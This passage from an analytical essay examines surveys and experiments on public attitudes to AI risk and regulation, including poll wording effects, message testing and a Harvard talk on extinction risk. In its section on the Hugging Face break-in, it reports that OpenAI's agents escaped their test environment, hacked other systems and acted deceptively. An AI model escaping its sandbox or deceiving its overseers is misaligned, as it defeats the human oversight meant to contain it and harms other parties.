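Rafe and colleagues chose the number of groups partly by judgment. The statistical fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most they tried, but they stopped at four because the gains were shrinking and a five-group model would have included a group with only 1.5% of the sample. The model also assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated within each group, which was wrong for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. The groups are therefore a useful summary of the answers, but they leave out much of how those answers are related.

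None of the three sets of questions described here asked whether AI safety rules mainly serve large companies. No group of people who believe this could have emerged, however common they are. Pew's 2024 questions didn't cover extinction either. (The purpose of a study can influence its groups too. Diffusion gives campaigners advice on building support for regulation and sorts the public partly by who is "shiftable", which isn't a category that a neutral researcher would need.)

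A pollster could find out how people combine the three objections without clustering, by asking the same people one clear question about each objection and counting how many give each of the eight possible combinations of answers.

### How German opinions connect

Clustering finds people who resemble each other, while a Bayesian network shows which opinions help predict which others. Each opinion is a point, and arrows connect opinions that remain related once the model accounts for the other connections. If fear is linked to support for laws only through a person's view of existing rules, then once you know that view, knowing their fear doesn't help you predict their support.

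Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, built such a network from a German telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over, conducted in June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. They used a computer to find most of the connections but ruled out some directions in advance, so that a person's opinion of AI couldn't determine their age, for example.

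In the model, 70% of people at least somewhat agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, and 90% thought there should be legal requirements for AI. Among those who strongly feared losing control of AI, 48% thought the proposed EU rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected the fear.

Somebody who complains that a particular law goes too far may still want AI to be regulated. Among people who thought the rules were too strict, 73% supported legal requirements, compared with 92% of those who thought the rules were appropriate and 93% of those who thought they weren't strict enough.

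We can roughly estimate support for legal requirements among people who strongly fear losing control of AI by multiplying the share of them who hold each view of the EU rules by the support among people with that view, then adding the results. This gives about 91%. The same calculation gives about 88% for people who strongly reject that fear. So the fear affects how strict people want the rules to be much more than whether they want any.

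The reasons for supporting rules also seem to differ with a person's general view of AI. Cremaschi and colleagues built separate networks for people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity, and included people who saw it as both in each network. Support for legal requirements was directly connected to voting intention among people who saw a risk, but only to opinion of the EU rules among people who saw an opportunity. This could mean that politics matters more to worried people, although a connection can also go undetected in a smaller sample.

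The arrows don't prove that one opinion causes another, since everyone answered only once. People might fear losing control because they think the rules are weak, or the reverse. The survey was also done only in Germany, before the events of 2026, so it is weak evidence about opinion in the rest of Europe now.

### Weakly connected opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most people's political opinions are only loosely connected. He compared ordinary Americans with candidates for Congress and measured how well a person's view on one issue predicted their view on another. On domestic issues, the average association was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public, on a scale where 0 means no relationship. He also found that many people changed their answers between interviews so haphazardly that they seemed to have no settled opinion.

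If this is true of AI, a person who gives two conflicting objections may never have compared them. Someone may have heard "it's only autocomplete" from a colleague and "China will win" on television, and repeats whichever fits the conversation.

Nobody seems to have repeated Converse's whole test on AI, but existing data allow partial tests. Rafe and colleagues measured how strongly the answers to each pair of their nine questions were related, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1. Worries about different problems were moderately related (0.33 to 0.45), but views on regulation were only weakly related to the other answers (0.09 to 0.17). People's fears about AI are therefore a poor guide to whether they think regulation has gone far enough, as Converse would have expected. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated because the questions about worry all used the same five-point scale.

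The German figures support the same conclusion. About 77% of people hadn't heard of the EU's AI regulation, but only 8% said they didn't know whether it was appropriate, so at least 69% must have judged a law they hadn't heard of before the survey. They may have been reacting sensibly to a description of it, but few of them can have had a settled opinion.

Christopher Achen, a critic of Converse, argued in 1975 that much of the instability in people's answers came from vague questions, which people with definite views can answer differently from one day to the next. This seems quite possible with AI, since "regulation" can mean a yearly report or a permanent ban. Loosely connected opinions can also be rational. For example, someone who fears AI but thinks the government would regulate it badly has a good reason to treat the danger of AI and the case for regulation as separate questions.

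### Disliking the remedy

People sometimes deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in 2014. In one experiment, they told Americans how much scientists expected the climate to warm, then described either government regulation or free-market technology as the remedy. Only 22% of Republicans who read about regulation accepted the forecast, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The remedy made no such difference to Democrats.

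The effect isn't confined to conservatives. In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the danger of violent break-ins when the proposed solution was to loosen gun laws. Each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that some people deny the danger because they don't want a federal licensing agency. No published experiment seems to have tested this. The most relevant study, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021. It found that individualism, the belief that people should look after themselves without interference from society, is an important influence on attitudes to AI. But it measured people's values and didn't vary the proposed remedy,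 so it can't show that anyone denied a risk to avoid a rule.

Solution aversion also occurs only in people who dislike the solution, and few Americans dislike independent safety standards. Only 9% oppose testing or audits, so it can't explain much about the public's view of them. It might explain more about views on a permanent ban on superintelligence, or about the views of committed opponents of government. But it doesn't fully explain even those, because several of the best-known opponents, including Sacks, admit that AI could be dangerous and criticize the remedy directly.

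Republicans are less likely than Democrats to call AI's risks very serious. The theory would predict this if Republicans expect the danger to justify more government, but they may simply be following Trump, who calls the danger a hoax. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving randomly chosen Republicans the same evidence of danger with different remedies, such as company insurance or federal licences, and then asking how dangerous they think AI is.

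### General distrust

Michael Wood and two colleagues at the University of Kent offered a third explanation in 2012. They found that students who thought it more believable that Princess Diana faked her own death also thought it more believable that she was murdered. Among other students, those who found it more believable that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his house also found it more believable that he was still alive afterwards. Wood and his colleagues argued that contradictory theories appealed to the same people because those people thought the authorities were hiding something.

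A person who distrusts AI companies could believe both that the companies exaggerate a danger and that they hide it, because both claims make the companies look dishonest.

Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues challenged the earlier finding in 2023. They showed that the relationship between contradictory theories comes mostly from people who reject both. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 people rate two claims from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). One claim is that AI is useless, and the other is that AI will soon seize power:

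- 70 people rate both claims 1.
- 15 people rate the first claim 5 and the second 3.
- 15 people rate the first claim 3 and the second 5.

The two ratings are strongly correlated (about 0.73), yet nobody rates both claims above the midpoint of 4. This happens because most people firmly reject both claims, while the others are a little more open to each. To find out whether people believe contradictory things, researchers have to count those who accept both claims rather than rely on the correlation.

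Researchers have tested whether general distrust affects attitudes to AI, but apparently not whether it contributes to contradictory beliefs about AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured "techno-skepticism", which includes cynicism about the intentions of people who develop new technology, and found that it was an important influence on attitudes to AI. Rafe and colleagues found that the Extreme Alarm group also rated speeding, drunk driving and four other local driving problems as more serious than any other group did. They take this as a sign of a general outlook on risk, but it could also mean that people who choose the strongest answer to one question tend to choose it for the next.

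Even if general distrust leads people to believe bad things about AI companies, it doesn't lead most of them to oppose regulation. Britain's Alarmed Populists are extremely distrustful, yet 96% of them want strong laws.

Researchers could test directly whether individuals hold contradictory objections by asking the same people whether AI companies exaggerate how often their agents break out of test environments, and whether the companies hide how often it happens. Anyone who agreed with both claims would hold contradictory beliefs. If few people agreed with both, the apparent contradictions in the public debate would mostly come from different people making different objections.

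## How wording, arguments and events change people's answers

In September 2026, one poll found that fewer than half of Americans wanted to pause AI development, and another found that more than three quarters wanted to slow it down or stop it. The results are compatible because the polls offered different answer choices. Arguments and news can also change what people say, though most studies of this are small and none has checked whether the change lasts.

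### Different answers to choose from

Politico offered two positions on AI development, and 48% chose a pause while 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30% chose to stop while 47% chose to slow down. Someone who wants slower development but not a halt can say so in Quinnipiac's poll, but has to pick the nearest option in Politico's. If everyone who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll would also have chosen a pause in Politico's, a little over a third of those who chose to slow down would have to do the same to reach 48%.

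The reasons attached to each answer also matter. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the Politico poll, describes the choice as pausing because AI is already good enough or continuing for "significant benefits". Someone who wants a pause because AI is dangerous therefore also has to accept the claim that AI is already good enough.

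Politico asked the same question in six countries, and support for a pause ranged only from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Comparing those countries is probably more reliable than comparing two American polls that asked different questions.

Figures about human survival need the same care. Politico's own summary was that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", and Common Dreams' headline, "Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity", changed "say" to "fear". Respondents had chosen between levels of risk, and 26 of the 63 percentage points came from people who chose "moderate", which could mean 2% or 30%. People who chose a low risk may also think AI *could* destroy humanity, so the 63% doesn't measure that belief either.

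Other polls show a similar split between strong and mild answers. One of them is a 2025 survey of 1,509 adults, described in Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025):

| Poll | Strong and mild answers together | Strong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 37% call the risk significant or destruction almost certain |
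| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% are at least somewhat concerned about human survival | 38% are very concerned |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 69% are at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans | 41% are very or extremely concerned |

In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% of Americans said there was a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That is close to the share who gave strong answers in the table. Roughly a third to two fifths of Americans therefore seem to be seriously worried, and another quarter to a third mildly worried. The number who reject the extinction warning depends on whether the mild group is counted among them, so it is better to decide that before looking at the totals.

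Leaving out a middle option can change a result even more. The October poll asked whether AI was good or bad for society, and 42% said good. Pew's question also offers "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, and in June 2026 37% chose it, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. The questions also differ in subject, since a person can think AI is good for society without being excited about it. Pew Research Center (2025) also reverses the order of the first two answers for some respondents, so that neither benefits from always coming first, and always puts the middle one last.

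### Agreement, missing answers and sponsors

Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, particularly if they have no firm opinion. Suppose that 45 people in 100 think AI is dangerous, 35 think it is safe, and 20 say yes to almost anything. Then 65 will say yes to "Is AI dangerous?" and 55 will say yes to "Is AI safe?", so two pollsters could report opposite majorities from the same population. They would avoid most of the problem by asking people to choose between "AI is dangerous" and "AI is safe".

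Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave weapons development and blackmail as examples. Of the respondents, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The wording makes "no" hard to choose, because it asks only whether AI *could* be dangerous and suggests ways in which it might be. The 17% is therefore not a reliable count of people who think AI cannot cause serious harm.

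The 20% who were unsure chose an answer that some polls don't offer. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters wanted careful development and 2 in 10 wanted rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Almost nobody was undecided, whereas 22% of Politico's respondents said they didn't know. Excluding those people from Politico's result raises support for a pause from 48% to 61%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

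A group that pays for a poll can influence the result without misreporting any answers. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, chose to ask about weapons and blackmail rather than, say, medical research. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger rules, often explains an issue before asking about it. In a June 2026 survey, AIPI (2026) told people that government experts were testing advanced models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, then described what supporters say. This helps people who have never heard of the tests, but it also means they answer just after reading about bioweapons. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) does present the opposing case, including the fear of falling behind China.

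Sponsorship can't explain all the support for regulation, because Quinnipiac and Pew don't campaign on AI and also find strong support. Sponsorship is a better reason to distrust exact percentages. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and similarly warned that results are "heavily dependent on question framing, sampling methods, and timing".

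### Wide concern, low priority

People can worry about AI and still vote on other issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Of all respondents, 25% thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

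That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction was likely and ranked AI in their top two. Roughly 7% of people who thought extinction was likely ranked AI in their top two, compared with about 5.5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but people who believed AI would probably kill everyone were only slightly more likely than others to treat it as a priority.

The phrase "don't care" in the title is unfair to these voters. Someone who can list only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care because those affect the household this month. They may also see nothing useful to do about AI, or suspect that neither party would act. Jain's own explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their lives, and that opinion can then change quickly.

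How pollsters measure importance also affects people's answers. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported, adults were about as likely to call protecting workers highly important as keeping AI under human control, and most said the same of the environment and the economy. They could call all of these important because the question didn't make them choose. When pollsters make voters name a single issue, very few name AI. In the October poll, less than 1% chose AI and data centres.

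A person who ranks AI ninth may still believe that it is deadly, so low salience is not evidence for any of the three objections. But it helps explain how Congress can fail to act on a proposal with 86% support. Politicians lose few votes by ignoring an issue that few people vote on, so lobbyists and party leaders have more influence over the outcome.

### The reported fall in concern about losing control

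The Seismic Foundation is a non-profit that tries to interest the public in AI risk. In November 2025, its researchers wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) that concern about losing control of AI was "holding steady" at around 60%, citing Seismic's 2025 report as one of their sources. The announcement of that report, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), said that concern about AI was on the edge of breaking through to the mainstream. These statements don't fit the claim by some AI safety campaigners that Seismic found concern about losing control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years.

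Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries for the report in June 2025. A single survey can't measure a fall over two years, so the 67% presumably comes from an earlier survey, which may have asked a different question in different places. The fall is unconfirmed unless someone can show that the two surveys asked matching questions.

Changing which answers count as "concerned" could easily produce a fall of this size. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025), 85% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned, 58% were very or extremely concerned, and 31% were extremely concerned. Comparing the first figure from one year with the last figure from another would show a large drop even if concern had not changed. This is a reason to check the 36%, although nobody has shown that it was produced this way.

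American surveys that repeat a question show no such fall. In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who think the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Neither question is specifically about losing control, but Reuters/Ipsos did ask about that and found little change between August 2025 and October 2026. Even so, there could have been a real fall in Seismic's four European countries (Britain, France, Germany and Poland).

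### Seismic's ranking of messages

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling.

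Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, the score for a message is

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

With these numbers, each message appeared about 3,500 times. The method prevents people from giving every message full marks, as they often do when rating messages one by one.

Of the six message themes, jobs had the highest average score, and children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

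This is good evidence that those three messages about extinction were less motivating than the others, but it doesn't show that they failed to motivate people. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 50% of people to sign a petition, one about children 49%, and one about extinction 48%. If people noticed the small difference, the extinction message could still rank last nearly every time. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme", but to show this they would have needed a comparison with people who read no message.

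Three messages is also a very small sample of a theme. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the average was about zero. A better message about extinction might have changed that theme's score too, especially after the events of 2026.

The test is only indirect evidence about the extinction objection, because it measured what people said would move them to act, not what they believed. Jain's survey shows how different those can be. Even the result for jobs is complicated by Seismic's focus groups, where people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw a political remedy and thought it was up to them to retrain.

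Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to testing, audits and liability rules that also protect against catastrophe, but they admit it might lead only to parental controls. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction don't make people care much less about present harms, so campaigners may not have to choose one subject. But their time and money are limited, and they could use Seismic's ranking to decide where to begin.

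### Company leaders' warnings and the Hugging Face story

The Hugging Face break-in gave campaigners an example that message testers didn't have in 2025. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to show their reactions.

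In July, Engagious's script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

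National polls changed little after the break-in, perhaps because most people hadn't heard of it.

The difference between the rounds is weaker evidence than it looks, because Engagious didn't randomly assign people to hear one version or the other. The August groups may have been easier to persuade from the start. The scripts also differed in other ways. The new one acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with a more popular one that it is dehumanising. Engagious gives no group sizes or dial scores, so readers can't judge how large the effect was. Engagious was also looking for a story that would build support for safety rules.

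Still, the result makes sense, because a company leader's warning might be self-serving, whereas the break-in harmed another company and embarrassed OpenAI. Engagious says participants treated the warnings as conjecture in July but no longer saw the danger as "fearmongering" in August. Of these studies, only this one comes close to testing the suspicion of company motives, though it tested whether people trusted the warnings, not whether they thought the rules would protect large companies. The break-in bears more on the objection about serious harm than on the one about extinction, even if it makes extinction feel more plausible.

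The finding about policy may matter more for legislators. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe:

- government testing of AI systems
- reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

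People evidently had other reasons to support these rules, so they didn't need to be persuaded that AI might kill everyone. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", which they associated with bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Some conservative men pointed out that American rules wouldn't bind China, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

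Engagious also tested a script for the other side, which promised great advances in health, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of its claims, so the script was weak, and the test doesn't show how they would have responded to the best arguments against regulation, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous survey answers from before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

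People gave two estimates of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming that nobody did much to restrain the companies. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a shift of only one range (from 40–60% to 60–80%) among the seven that people could choose. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the ranges' midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people moved up and 6 moved down.

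People who knew less beforehand changed more:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20% of experts who moved down were only two people, so that row is very weak evidence. The overall pattern is more believable, because people learn less from an argument they have already heard.

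This is the most direct test here of whether an argument can weaken the extinction objection, and it suggests that an hour of argument can weaken it a little. But people who choose to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* aren't typical of the public, and most of this audience didn't hold the objection in the first place. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same words.

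The study also lacked a comparison group that heard a different talk, or none. Some people may have given a higher number because it seemed to be what the organisers wanted, though anonymity should have reduced this. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the average rise would be too high. (The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper, and Soares has an obvious interest in showing that his argument works.)

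### Choosing between kinds of regulation

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) ran a much larger randomized experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and compared pairs of imaginary proposals for each use. The proposals differed in whether they aimed for safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

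In this conjoint experiment, the features of the proposals vary at random, so those that aim at safety have, on average, the same mix of other features as those that aim at innovation. Any overall difference in how often people choose them should therefore be due to the aim.

People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or about 56% of the time against 44%. This gap understates their preference for safety because the two proposals in a pair often had the same aim, so it couldn't affect the choice. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people must have chosen the safety proposal about six times in ten.

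The preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. Preferences also varied by country. Americans clearly preferred safety and government control but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Brazilians slightly preferred company control. In China, the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance.

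The modest preference for government control is a useful check on Stone's British question, which made people choose between strong laws and trusting companies. In the experiment, control was one of three features, and respondents could accept company control to get something they wanted more. (The other countries also affected the average, so the results aren't directly comparable.)

The experiment is most relevant to the objection about serious harm. People who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety over innovation, so someone who became convinced that AI was harmless might well care less about strict rules. We can learn little from it about extinction, because the three uses of AI it covered were more ordinary.

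Lundgren and Tallberg also found no significant relationship between trust in technology firms and support for AI regulation. If most people who distrusted the firms expected them to capture the rules, distrust would probably reduce support. It didn't seem to, though nobody asked respondents about capture directly.

### Whether the changes last

None of these studies measured lasting change. Seismic ranked its messages in a single survey, Engagious recorded reactions during the session, and the Harvard audience answered the second survey before going home. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people once and weren't trying to change their minds. Dreksler and colleagues say the field has too few high-quality studies that track opinion over time.

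The Hugging Face story would be a good subject for a better test. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the story, company leaders' warnings, or nothing about AI. They could then ask about each of the three objections, a specific rule and voting priorities, and repeat the questions a month later.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups near 50%, a three-group study would need about 1,570 people in each group, or roughly 4,700 in total. If 30% didn't return for the second survey, it would have to start with about 6,700. That is larger than any single experiment by Hoes and Gilardi but less than half the size of Lundgren and Tallberg's.
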